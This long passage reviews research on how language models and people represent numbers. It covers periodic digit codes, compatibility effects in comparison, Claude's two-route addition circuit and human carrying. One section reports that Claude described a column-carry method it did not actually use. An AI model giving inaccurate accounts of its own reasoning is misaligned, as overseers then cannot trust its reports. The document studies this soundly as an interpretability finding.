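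The addition depended on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. They fell into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group wrote to the circle of its own period. When Feucht and colleagues switched off these 28 neurons, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%, but when they switched off all the other neurons in that MLP, it fell only to 86%. Switching off just the two neurons of period 2 moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity, as one would expect if the circles with short periods separate neighbouring numbers.

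Each neuron in Llama's MLPs takes two readings of the hidden state and multiplies them. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons took one reading from each operand, giving the kind of product the trigonometric identity requires. On ordinary sums, all 28 neurons mixed both operands in both readings, so the match with the identity is less clear. In both cases, the outputs of the neurons for each period added up to a vector pointing to the answer on that period's circle. Feucht and colleagues also changed the answers by rewriting the positions on the circles, but they had to make the new signal ten times as strong as the original, so the later layers probably draw on other information too.

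### Spikes without last digits

Periodic codes are common across models. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the embeddings of number tokens in eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The same 63 frequencies were strongest in all eight, while the models agreed much less on random tokens. The researchers chose 63 because it was the largest count with perfect agreement, which makes the result look neater than it is. But probes built from sine waves also recovered numbers from the models' internal states with more than 90% accuracy in most tests.

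They then took multiplications and divisions that a model had got wrong and moved its internal state towards the wave pattern for the right answer. This corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. The experiment shows that models can use such patterns, but it doesn't show that imprecise waves caused the errors, because the pattern contained the answer.

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in an even wider range of systems, including GPT-2, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3, several networks that are not transformers, and older methods that only learn a list of numbers for each word. The spikes appeared even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in a large set of web text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. A spike can therefore reflect how common numbers like 50 and 100 are, without any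 knowledge of last digits.

Fu and colleagues proved that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for reading out a remainder with a linear probe. Let Φ be the total strength of the waves that repeat every T numbers. If Φ is zero, no linear probe can predict the remainder after division by T better than chance. But however large Φ is, there are codes from which no linear probe can do noticeably better than chance, because Φ measures only the distance between the average positions of the T groups of numbers that share a remainder. The numbers within a group may be scattered widely around their average.

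For T = 10, suppose that a code places each number below 100 at a single position:

position = units digit + B × tens digit

If B is 0.01, all numbers ending in 7 lie between 7.00 and 7.09, well away from those ending in 8, and a probe can read the last digit easily. If B is 10, the position is the number itself, and numbers ending in 7 are mixed with all the others. The average positions of neighbouring groups are 1 apart in both codes, so Φ is the same.

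Fu and colleagues found the same thing in real networks when they trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same ten billion tokens. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, probes for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer and about 0 on the LSTM, although the LSTM's waves at period 10 were stronger.

The training text also mattered. Replacing every number in it with one drawn at random according to overall frequency left the transformer's spikes in place but reduced its score to chance. Swapping the numbers between texts, which kept numbers from the same text together but separated them from their words, gave a score of 29. Models seem to learn last digits from the contexts in which numbers occur. Even the best networks scored near chance on remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9, which matter less in decimal writing.

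The base in which numbers are written also affects the periods. Models trained only on sums in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15, while models trained in base 16 learned none. The periods 2, 5 and 10 in ordinary models seem to come from people writing numbers in base 10. Because of the theorem, the spikes alone are weak evidence for the helix in GPT-J, so the case for it depends on the patching experiments.

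### Odd and even in human judgements

People know that 7 is odd and ends in the same digit as 27, but it is less clear whether these facts affect how they represent 7 when a task doesn't require them. In 1975 Shepard, Kilpatric and Cunningham asked adults how similar pairs of numbers from 0 to 9 were, shown as digits, words or dots, and drew a map with similar numbers close together. *Beyond Magnitude*, by Murphy, Rogers and colleagues, reports that the map reflected size, whether numbers were odd or even, and whether they were powers of two or three. The 1975 study had only four participants, all students or colleagues of Shepard at Stanford.

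Murphy and colleagues repeated the test with more people, who had to decide which of two digits was more like a third. Twenty-three undergraduates relied mainly on size. A classifier using the map of their judgements sorted large from small digits with 77% accuracy but got odd and even wrong every time. A classifier can score below chance when it learns from only eight digits and predicts the ninth. For nine graduate students in mathematics and computer science, accuracy was 77% for odd and even but only 44% for size. When the researchers told another group of undergraduates to ignore size, odd and even digits separated perfectly, though size remained visible. All participants had read beforehand that numbers can be odd, even or prime, so the instructions may have prompted some of these judgements.

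Children's judgements develop similarly. Jansen and Foushee, in *Similarity judgments determine consistency of implicit number conceptions across ages*, summarize earlier findings that kindergarteners attend only to size and that whether a number is odd or even begins to matter by middle school. People thus seem to pick up this distinction through schooling.

Campbell and Clark (1988) found evidence that does not rely on asking people to judge similarity. They reanalysed the errors of HY, a patient with brain damage who often misread digits. He tended to replace a digit with one that looked similar, was close in size, or had the same parity (odd or even). This suggests that parity is part of the code people use to read digits, at least in this patient.

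This evidence is far from showing rotation. Whether a number is odd or even is the simplest periodic feature, with only two positions. Shepard's and Murphy's participants saw only the digits 0 to 9, so their judgements could not show whether people represent 7, 17 and 27 as alike, as a circle of period 10 does. The maps Murphy and colleagues describe also do not indicate a period of 5, which would put 2 next to 7.

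Similarity ratings from language models do not reveal circles either. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, size and spelling together explained about 73% of the variation in six models' ratings, and the measure of spelling treats the last digit like any other. The researchers did not fit a separate term for shared last digits, so a period of 10 could be part of what spelling explained. They also collected no human ratings to compare with the models'.

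None of the human evidence concerns calculation. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits form a kind of helix, with periods of 10, 100 and so on. They also note that people add with digits rather than slide rules because digits tolerate small errors, and that models may prefer circles to lines for the same reason. But a person who adds 27 and 48 in columns gets 15 from the units, whereas a circle of period 10 gives only 5.

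## Whole numbers or separate digits

Column addition treats 47 as a 4 and a 7, while the approximate number system would treat it as one quantity a little under 50. Psychologists call these the decomposed and holistic accounts of how people process two-digit numbers. They have tested the accounts mostly by asking people to compare numbers, because someone can find the larger of 47 and 62 either by judging two quantities or by seeing that 6 is more than 4. The same question arises for language models, where the answer depends partly on tokenization. Llama 3 8B receives 47 as one token, while Mistral 7B receives a 4 and then a 7.

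### Larger or smaller than 55

The simplest way to compare two-digit numbers digit by digit is to compare the tens and look at the units only if the tens are equal. Someone using this method would take as long to decide that 31 is smaller than 55 as to decide that 39 is. Dehaene, Dupoux and Mehler (1990), in *Is Numerical Comparison Digital?*, showed 35 French volunteers the numbers from 11 to 99 one at a time and asked them to press one key for numbers above 55 and another for numbers below.

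The units digit affected response times, which rose within a decade by about 2.6 milliseconds for each step towards 55. This is close to the 3.0 milliseconds predicted by a smooth curve based on the logarithm of the distance from 55. Outside the fifties, the units had no further effect once Dehaene and colleagues had allowed for distance, as expected if people compare whole magnitudes.

However, the curve had a jump. People took 84 milliseconds longer to respond to 50 than to 49, while other neighbouring numbers in that range differed by about 13 milliseconds on average. A magnitude has no decade boundaries, so the digits must matter at some stage. The jumps disappeared when people compared numbers with 65. With 66, a jump of 170 milliseconds appeared between 70 and 69, though only 12 people took part. Since 65 and 66 are almost the same size, Dehaene and colleagues suspected that the repeated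 digit in 55 and 66 caused the jumps. It might draw attention to numbers that begin with the same digit and slow their conversion into a magnitude, while the comparison still uses whole numbers. They admitted that this conversion stage was poorly specified and hard to test.

Dehaene and colleagues also considered a rival explanation, in which people compare the tens and the units at the same time and slow down when the two comparisons disagree. On this account, people should compare 33 with 55 faster than 37 with 55, because both digits of 33 are smaller than 5, while the 7 in 37 is larger. But 33 is also further from 55, so the holistic account predicts the same difference. To separate the two accounts, they showed the tens and units digits at different moments. If the units interfere, showing them first should increase the interference, but it did not, which favours the holistic account.

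### When the units digit disagrees

Varying both numbers separates the accounts better, because the larger number can then have the smaller units digit while the distance stays the same. Nuerk, Weger and Willmes (2001), in *Decade breaks in the mental number line?*, used pairs of this kind. The pair 42 and 57 is compatible, because the larger number has both the larger tens digit and the larger units digit. The pair 47 and 62 is incompatible, because 62 has the larger tens digit but 47 has the larger units digit. Both pairs differ by 15, but the ratio is slightly smaller for 47 and 62 (1.32 against 1.36), which would make them a little harder to compare even on a holistic number line. According to *Attention allows the SNARC effect to operate on multiple number lines*, the researchers therefore matched the two types of pair on logarithmic distance as well.

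When comparing two-digit numbers, people are slower and make more errors on incompatible pairs, in which the larger number has the smaller unit digit, as in 47 and 62. *On the perceptual generality of the unit decade compatibility effect* (2004) describes this effect as inconsistent with a single number line that represents each number as a whole.

The effect has held up well. Sumalvico and Nuerk, in *Two-Digit Number Processing Is Decomposed and Not Analog*, collected 68 experiments from 63 studies. In the 56 experiments that allowed an estimate, the average effect size (η²) was 0.37, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that compatibility accounts for all the variation. This is large, but the effect varied strongly with the experiment's design and participants. *Cognitive control in number processing* describes one cause of the variation, which is that the effect grows with the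 proportion of pairs that share a tens digit, such as 53 and 58. People have to rely on the units more often when there are more of these pairs, so they probably pay more attention to them. The effect is also larger in German, where the word for 47 means "seven and forty", than in English.

The title of Sumalvico and Nuerk's analysis is stronger than the effect justifies. Interference from the units digit is good evidence that people compare the units separately, but they may also represent the whole magnitude. Hybrid models include both. In the one Nuerk and Willmes proposed in 2005, people represent a number as a whole and also place its digits on separate number lines that influence one another. Sass and colleagues (2013) found evidence for a hybrid model, and *Congruency and distance effects vary across simultaneous and sequential two-digit integer, fraction, and decimal 2AFC tasks* reports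 both a distance effect and interference between components for all three kinds of number. The overall distance predicted performance well even where the components interfered.

People may also process the digits separately and then combine them. In *Parallel and serial processes in number-to-quantity conversion*, participants pointed to where a two-digit number belonged on a line, and one of its digits sometimes appeared late. Delaying the tens digit delayed its influence on the finger's path by the same amount. Delaying the units digit delayed its influence by 35 milliseconds less than the lag, so people seem to hold the units digit for about that long before using it, even when both digits appear together. Participants still ended up pointing to a single position, so they must have combined the digits at some stage.

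### A circle for each digit

Llama's tokenizer turns 47 into a single token that doesn't show its digits, while Mistral's produces a separate token for each digit, which the model has to combine. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that both models nonetheless represent numbers in a similar way, as separate base-10 digits.

They recorded each model's internal state h at the last token of every number up to 2,000. For each decimal place, they trained a probe P to turn this state into a point on a circle of period 10:

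P · h ≈ ( cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10) )

Here d is the digit in that place. For 375, the three probes should give angles of 108°, 252° and 180°. On numbers left out of training, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers from the third upwards. Probes for base-5 digits scored 67% and 72%, and probes for most other bases scored no more than 16%. A probe that placed the whole number on one circle of period 2,000 was right less than 1% of the time.

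That last comparison is a stricter test of the holistic account than it looks, because neighbouring numbers are only 0.18° apart on a circle of period 2,000, while neighbouring digits are 36° apart on a circle of period 10. A model could represent a number's approximate magnitude well and still fail the test completely.

The probes also cannot easily distinguish a separate circle for the tens digit from the circle of period 100 that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J. On that circle, the numbers from 40 to 49 lie between 144° and 176.4°. If a probe turns the circle back by 16.2°, all ten numbers fall within 18° of 144°, the angle for 4 on a tens-digit circle, so the probe can read their tens digit as 4.

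Levy and Geva also tested the Llama probes on number words. Although trained only on numerals, the probes at layer 14 recovered 68.6% of the numbers from "zero" to "fifty". This resembles McCloskey's abstract code, which is the same for numerals and number words.

To test whether Llama uses these digit circles, the researchers gave it problems such as "375 + 0 =" and, at the third layer, moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle. Moving the tens digit should turn 7 into 2 and the answer into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A random number would match the target 0.1% of the time, and a comparable edit along a straight number line succeeded in less than 1% of cases. The model therefore uses the digit circles to some extent, but it probably also has the number in another form or had already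 passed it on before the third layer.

### Errors of exactly ten or a hundred

Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. A model that added blurred magnitudes would mostly produce near misses instead. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the units digit. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, the model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834. GPT-4o made similar errors, though only on sums with many more operands.

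This is good evidence that the models do not add on a blurred number line, but weaker evidence about how they store numbers, because a mistake in one column or carry also produces an error of exactly 10 or 100.

Comparison is a cleaner test because it involves no carrying. Levy and Geva asked Llama which number was larger in pairs that differed in a single digit, such as 121 and 171. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. People should find it much harder to compare numbers a few units apart than numbers several hundred apart, so Llama showed no sign here of the human distance effect.

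### Similar as strings or as quantities

Numbers can be close in their digits in two ways. In a place-value code, the 7 in 785 stands for seven hundreds, so changing it to 6 is a large change. In edit distance, that change counts no more than changing the 5 to a 4. When people process digits separately, they still respect place value, since they treat the tens digit as decisive even when the units digit interferes.

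The similarity ratings in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* depended partly on edit distance. On average across the six models, logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variation, and edit distance alone explained 21%. When the prompt marked the numbers as text, as in "str(785)", the figures were 41% and 31%. When Llama 3.1 70B rated numbers in base 4, logarithmic distance explained 34% and edit distance 37%, compared with 78% and 11% in base 10. The researchers treated every number below 1,000 as a single token in all six models, but this may not be true of Mixtral, since the related Mistral 7B tokenizes each digit separately.

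The spelling of numbers can lead models to make wrong decisions. In one test, the task called for a compound at a concentration of 785 parts per million, and the model had to choose the more similar of two test tubes, at 685 and 791. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly chose the tube that shared more digits with the target in 37% of such problems with three-digit numbers and 47% with five-digit numbers, which is close to guessing. Llama 3.1 70B made this mistake in 11% and 19% of cases, and GPT-4o in fewer than 1%.

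The problem seems to be worse in embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers for tasks such as search. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that the models' similarity scores followed the overlap between number strings more closely than the distance between the numbers, even in recent large models.

### Crossing from 99 to 100

The length of a numeral also affects how models represent it. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, gave six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters sentences containing numbers from 4 to 20 and measured the distances between their internal states. Cacioli then compared a purely logarithmic scale with one that adds a fixed amount when two numbers have different digit counts:

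distance(x, y) = |ln x − ln y| + 1 if only one of them is below 10

The extra step improved the fit at every layer analysed in all six models, but an equivalent step at 15 made it worse. The step raised the rank correlation by 0.16 to 0.48 around 100, compared with 0.02 to 0.09 around 10.

Token count can't fully explain the step, because Llama 3 showed it too, and Llama 3 has a single token for each of these numbers. In Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi, numbers with more digits take up more tokens. Cacioli attributes the larger effect at 100 partly to an extra token in every model, but Llama 3 has no extra token there, and its effect at 100 was still larger than those of Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. Llama 3 seems to learn how long a numeral is, or how people use numbers of that length, even though its token count doesn't vary with length.

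The step also appeared in the models' answers. When Cacioli asked which of two numbers was larger, four of the models were almost always right, but the gap between the logits of the two answers was wider for pairs with different numbers of digits than for equally distant pairs with the same number of digits. People may behave similarly. *Decimal fraction representations are not distinct from natural number representations* describes a computational model of human comparison that predicts faster responses when one number has more digits than the other.

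Cacioli also likens the step to the jumps in response time that Dehaene and colleagues found at 50 and 60. That comparison is looser, because 49 and 50 have the same number of digits. Cacioli's closest test is the control at 150, where a new decade begins but the number of digits stays the same. A step there improved the fit by only 0.01 to 0.04. Cacioli suggests that the nearby boundary at 100 caused this improvement, but it could also be a small decade effect.

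### A compatibility test for language models

Nobody appears to have tested a language model for the unit-decade compatibility effect. Levy and Geva used pairs of numbers that differed in only one digit, so comparing the digits separately could never give conflicting answers. Hu and colleagues tested only the numbers from one to nine, and Cacioli cites the effect without testing for it.

A researcher could test whether a language model compares whole numbers or separate digits by asking it which number is larger in pairs such as 44 and 59, 47 and 62, and 50 and 65. All three pairs differ by 15, but only 47 and 62 are incompatible, meaning that the larger number has the smaller units digit. Their logarithmic distance is 0.277, almost the same as the average of 0.278 for the two compatible pairs. The researcher would present the options in both orders, because many models favour one position,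 and measure the gap between the logits of the two answers. Accuracy would be a poor measure because capable models rarely get such comparisons wrong. If the model compares whole magnitudes, the gap for 47 and 62 should fall between the other two. If the units digits interfere, the gap should be smaller than both, and this should hold across many such triplets.

Shaki and colleagues have already given GPT-3 another conflict test from psychology, using pairs of number words with one in capitals and the other in small letters. For the compatibility test, the answer options should be labels such as A and B instead of the numbers themselves. Otherwise, Mistral 7B would start its answer with a tens digit, and the units would be irrelevant at that point.

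Running the test on both Llama 3 and Mistral would show how much the result depends on tokenization. If only Mistral did worse on incompatible pairs, the likely cause would be that it receives each digit as a separate token. If Llama did worse on them too, the digit circles would be the most likely cause, and a researcher could remove the units-digit circle to see whether incompatible pairs became easier and compatible ones harder. Adding examples such as 53 and 58 to the prompt would show whether the effect grows when the units digit matters more often, as it does in people.

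## Adding by an approximate route and a last-digit route at once

People may hold a two-digit number both as an overall size and as separate digits. Something similar seems to happen when Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that one group of its internal components estimated the sum at about 92, while another computed that the last digit was 5. Together, these results gave 95.

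### Tracing a sum with attribution graphs

Single neurons in a large model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes a circuit of neurons hard to interpret. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of Claude's MLP layers. It has 30 million artificial units, called features, and a few hundred are active on a typical token. A feature tends to respond to fewer kinds of text than a neuron does, so it is easier to label.

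The researchers then drew an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, and each edge measures how much one feature raised or lowered another feature or the logit of an answer. They removed the parts that hardly affected the answer and grouped similar features by hand. Where the features failed to reproduce Claude's activity, the researchers added the difference as an "error node", which nobody can interpret. Because the graph describes the substitute network, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers changed the features' contributions inside Claude itself.

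To label the features for addition, they ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign on a grid, with a on one axis and b on the other. These operand plots show at a glance what a feature responds to:

| Pattern on the grid | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|
| One broad stripe along an axis | One operand close to a certain number, such as 57 |
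| Thin stripes ten apart | One operand with a certain last digit, such as 9 |
| A diagonal band | A sum close to a certain number, such as 92 |
| A single patch | Two operands close to certain numbers, such as 36 and 60 |
| A lattice of separate points | Two operands with certain last digits, such as 6 and 9 |

The researchers used the plots to correct some of their mistakes. From examples of ordinary text, they had thought the feature for 6 and 9 responded to any sum ending in 5.

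### From 36 and 59 to 95

On the approximate route, features for "add something near 57" activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates features for a sum near 92. On the last-digit route, features for a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which activates features for a sum ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues call the features in the middle of each route lookup table features, because they link a pair of inputs to a result, like an entry in an addition table.

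Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so a rough sum is enough to choose between them. A rough sum of 92 leads to 95, which is 3 away, rather than 85, which is 7 away. The method gives the right answer whenever the rough sum is less than 5 away from the true one. A rough sum of 89 would lead to 85, an error of ten, which is the kind of error GPT-J mostly makes. No separate step carries a 1 from the units to the tens, because the approximate route already uses the whole of both numbers.

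A simple feature adds a contribution u(a) from one operand to a contribution v(b) from the other, and is active if the total is above zero. Such a feature can't respond to every pair of digits that sums to 5 and to no other pairs. If it responded to both 1+4 and 2+3, then u(1) + v(4) and u(2) + v(3) would both be positive, and so would their total. But the same four terms also make up the totals for 1+3 and 2+4, so at least one of those would be positive too, and the feature would wrongly respond to a sum of 4 or 6. A network of these features therefore needs an intermediate lookup step that recognizes particular pairs. The transcoder's own features have the same constraint, however, so it would need lookup features even if Claude did the step differently.

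Anthropic's researchers tested the graph by reversing the activity of groups of features in Claude. When they reversed the features for a last digit of 6, the last-digit route weakened, the rough sum survived, and Claude answered 98, which ends in 8 as 9+9 does. By the same logic, reversing the features for a last digit of 9 should have led to 92, from 6+6, but Claude answered 91. Reversing the lookup features for 6 and 9 spread the answer over a range of about five numbers. The experiments are evidence that the two routes are separable, but they do not show that every wrong answer has a simple arithmetical explanation.

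### Journal years and other hidden sums

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts without a plus sign. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes was due to end at minute 45. In a table of business costs, it was active just after an entry of 26,880 in a column that rose by about 9,000 per row, and the next entry began with 35.

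Lindsey and colleagues looked most closely at a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960 and published one volume number per year, so volume 36 dates from 1995 (1959 + 36). The graph for the model's prediction of the year contained five of the features from ordinary addition. It also contained features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in a year ending in 0, so the model represented the founding date, too, both approximately and by its exact last digit.

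The researchers then replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, and Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This swap is better evidence than suppressing a feature, because suppression can damage an answer in many ways, while the swap produced the specific wrong year expected from the features' labels. The swap also shows that Claude uses this feature for addition generally, not just in exercises. It is still unknown how Claude recognizes that a reference calls for addition.

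Claude can also use a sum without writing it down. It correctly completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4+5 push the output towards 9, but they also feed into features that use the 9 for the multiplication. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, seem to determine which effect is stronger.

### Limits and partial replications

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are successes. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why Claude copies information from one token and not another. The transcoder reproduces Claude's activity with an average error of about 22%, and the error nodes that represent this gap could hide a carrying step. The evidence that the two routes exist is therefore stronger than the evidence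 that Claude uses nothing else.

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic has not released Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights. They have used the method on open models, though not always to study addition. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a test in which GPT-2 Small had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. The transcoder recovered features that favour larger numbers, so the method works on at least one other arithmetic-like task.

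In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the closest replication for addition, using ordinary neurons instead of a transcoder. They traced Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on all 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99 and measured how well each neuron's contribution separated sums with a given last digit from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and both 0 and 1 are perfect separation. For each of the ten last digits, they found a neuron that scored at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The neurons for the tens digit were noisier, and Arora and colleagues suggest these may track the approximate sum instead.

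As a check, the researchers searched for neurons that respond to remainders after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found almost none, except for 2 and 5. One neuron favoured odd sums, and one in the last layer lowered the right answer's score when the sum was not a multiple of 5. However, they searched only for properties they already expected and did not look for the lookup step.

*ADAG* (2026) describes a method that groups neurons automatically, so it needs no such expectations. On 18+24 in the same Llama model, one group was active for sums near 42 and another for even sums. The first group was also active near 140, so it may track a rough position within each hundred rather than the size of the sum. If Claude's features for "near 92" behaved this way, they would have less in common with human number sense than their label suggests. However, the operand plots stop at 99+99, and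 the published labels don't show whether the features do behave this way.

Automatic labelling has so far failed to find the two routes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports a test on about 200 additions, in which a language model grouped and named the features. The names included "plus signs" and "year digits", but almost none described a step in the calculation. They still scored well on the usual measures of quality, so a high score doesn't show that an explanation covers the mechanism. The task may also have hidden the last-digit route. In the published examples the model had to produce only the first digit of the answer, such as the 5 of 519 for 114+405, and the last digit matters little there.

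### How adults add 36 and 59

Adults use several methods for two-digit sums. Lemaire and Arnaud (2008) distinguished nine among younger and older adults, most of which split numbers or round them. Three common ones are:

- Splitting both numbers: 30 + 50 = 80, 6 + 9 = 15, 80 + 15 = 95.
- Adding one number in parts: 36 + 50 = 86, 86 + 9 = 95.
- Rounding and adjusting: 36 + 60 = 96, 96 − 1 = 95.

Splitting resembles Claude's last-digit route because both treat the units separately and rely on a memorized 6+9, but the person keeps the whole 15, while Claude's route keeps only the 5. Rounding resembles the approximate route because it begins with a number close to the answer. But the person knows that 96 is exactly 1 too high and subtracts 1, while Claude never corrects its 92 and uses it only to choose among numbers ending in 5.

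People could hardly use Claude's method with their approximate number system alone. For someone with a Weber fraction of 0.15, if the standard deviation of each number's estimate is proportional to the number's size, the estimated sum of 36 and 59 has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(36² + 59²), or about 10. The estimate would fall within 5 of the true sum only about 37% of the time, so even a person who knew the last digit would usually pick the wrong number. An estimate from the digits, such as 40+60, is much more precise.

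### Judging an answer by its size and last digit

People use rough size and properties of the last digit when they judge whether a given answer is right. In 1978 Ashcraft and Battaglia asked students whether single-digit additions, shown with an answer, were true or false. The students rejected answers that were wrong by 5 or 6 faster than answers that were wrong by 1 or 2. This is called the split effect, after the distance between the proposed answer and the right one. The distance should not matter if people always worked out the sum and checked whether the digits matched. They may instead compare the sizes of the two answers, or reject an absurd answer without finishing the calculation.

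Parity gives people another shortcut. A sum of two whole numbers is odd only if exactly one of them is odd. Krueger and Hallford (1984) found that people reject wrong sums faster and more accurately if they break this rule. The two cues can conflict, because an answer that is off by 1 has the wrong parity and an answer that is off by 2 does not. For 36+59, the cues give the following results:

| Proposed answer | Rough size | Parity | Last digit |
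|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | Plausible | Wrong | Wrong |
| 97 | Plausible | Right | Wrong |
| 85 | A little low | Right | Right |
| 135 | Much too high | Right | Right |

Products can also be checked with the fives rule, which says that any multiple of 5 ends in 0 or 5. Someone who knows the rule can reject 7 × 5 = 36 without working out the product. Lemaire and Reder (1999) found that the parity effect in multiplication was larger when both factors were even, and when more of the wrong answers in the experiment broke the parity rule. They found a similar pattern for the fives rule. People thus seem to choose these checks when they are useful rather than apply them automatically.

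Lochy and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2000. Three quarters of products are even, so an even answer may look more familiar. In their experiment, people were slow to reject even answers when both factors were odd, although the parity rule should have excluded those answers. This objection applies less to addition, where even and odd sums are equally common, so Krueger and Hallford's result on sums is better evidence for a parity rule than the results on products.

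People can also benefit from two checks at once. Hinault, Dufau and Lemaire (2014) found that people rejected a wrong product faster when it broke both the parity rule and the fives rule than when it broke only one. Both rules can be checked from the last digit, though, so the result is not evidence that people combine the last digit with a rough size, as Claude does.

These experiments also don't show how people produce an answer. People can reject 94 as the answer to 36+59 just by noticing that the sum must be odd. Knowing that a sum is odd still leaves 99 possibilities between 0 and 198, and knowing its last digit leaves 20. A proposed answer can also affect memory. Campbell reported in 1987 that seeing a product beforehand changes how easily people recall the right one, and Zbrodoff and Logan argued in 1990 that people often judge an equation as a whole instead of solving it and comparing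 the answers.

Producing an answer and checking one are more alike for a language model than for a person, because each feature raises or lowers the logits of many candidate answers at the same time. Claude arrives at 95 a little like a person who checks every possible answer for size and last digit and accepts the one that passes both checks. A person can't check that many answers at once, which may be why people use these cues mostly to reject answers that someone else has proposed.

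### What people and models report about their methods

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for 36+59 in one word and then asked how it had got 95. Claude answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced how Claude produced the 95 in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. Claude's description is partly right, because it does look up 6+9, but the graph contains no carried 1 and the description leaves out the approximate route.

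Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude's explanation of a sum can differ from its method because it learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to calculate in a single pass without such guidance. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson similarly argued in 1977 that people often have no access to the causes of their own behaviour, and instead explain it with reasons that their culture makes plausible.

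Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) found signs that people's reports of how they do simple arithmetic can be inaccurate, and that asking for a report can change the method they use. In earlier studies, adults were asked how they solved each problem, and many said they sometimes counted or worked out the answer instead of remembering it. Kirk and Ashcraft gave some participants instructions that made remembering seem normal, and others instructions that made working out the answer seem normal. Participants' reports shifted toward the method their instructions favored. Their response times changed too, so some of them probably changed their method and not just their description of it.

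Others have defended people's reports of how they solve arithmetic problems. Smith-Chant and LeFevre (2003) found that asking for these reports mainly affected less skilled participants on the harder problems. Grabner and De Smedt (2011) found different patterns of electrical brain activity for problems whose answers people said they had remembered and problems they said they had worked out, so the reports must contain real information, at least about this broad distinction. But people can also use a method before they can report it. Siegler and Stern (1998) gave German second graders problems such as 18 + 24 − 24, and most of the children began to answer much faster, evidently by skipping the calculation, before they first described the shortcut.

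Tracing showed that Claude, like Siegler and Stern's children, did not calculate the way it said it did. But asking Claude about its method can't have changed how it calculated, because the question came after the answer. Asking it to write out the steps before answering would be a different experiment, because Claude could then use the written 15 and the carried 1 to produce 95.

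## Carrying

Claude 3.5 Haiku could add 36 and 59 without a separate carrying step, because a rough sum was enough to settle the tens digit. This shortcut is harder to use with longer numbers, especially if a model writes the answer one digit at a time. A person adding 147 and 255 on paper starts at the right. The units add up to 12, so they write 2 and carry 1. The tens add up to 4+5+1 = 10, so they write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds add up to 1+2+1 = 4, which gives 402.

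In 147+255 = 402, a model that writes one digit at a time from left to right has to produce the 4 first. The tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds digit depends on the units, two columns away. A model that looks only one column ahead finds no carry and writes 3. A carry can also travel further, as in 55555+44445 = 100000, where the first digit depends on all five columns.

### The carry effect in people

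People are slower and make more errors on sums that need a carry, which psychologists call the carry effect. *Word problems*, a review of research on arithmetic problems told as stories, illustrates it with 14+9 and 11+12. Both make 23, but 14+9 takes longer.

Imbo, Vandierendonck and Vergauwe (2007) attribute the difficulty of carrying to working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they use it. When a column produces a carry, a person has to remember the 1 until they add it to the next column, and forgetting it makes the answer wrong. People take longer to solve problems with more carries, and carrying mistakes are one of the most common causes of errors in mental arithmetic.

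Fürst and Hitch (2000), in *Separate roles for executive and phonological components of working memory*, interfered with two parts of working memory while people added three-digit numbers. In one experiment, suppressing participants' inner speech by keeping their speech occupied impaired addition when the numbers appeared only briefly, but not when they stayed visible. In the other, a second task that required control of attention impaired addition even when the numbers stayed visible. Thus, when people can see the numbers, they no longer have to remember the problem, but they still have to manage the steps. According to *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, carrying increases the load on both inner speech and attentional control.

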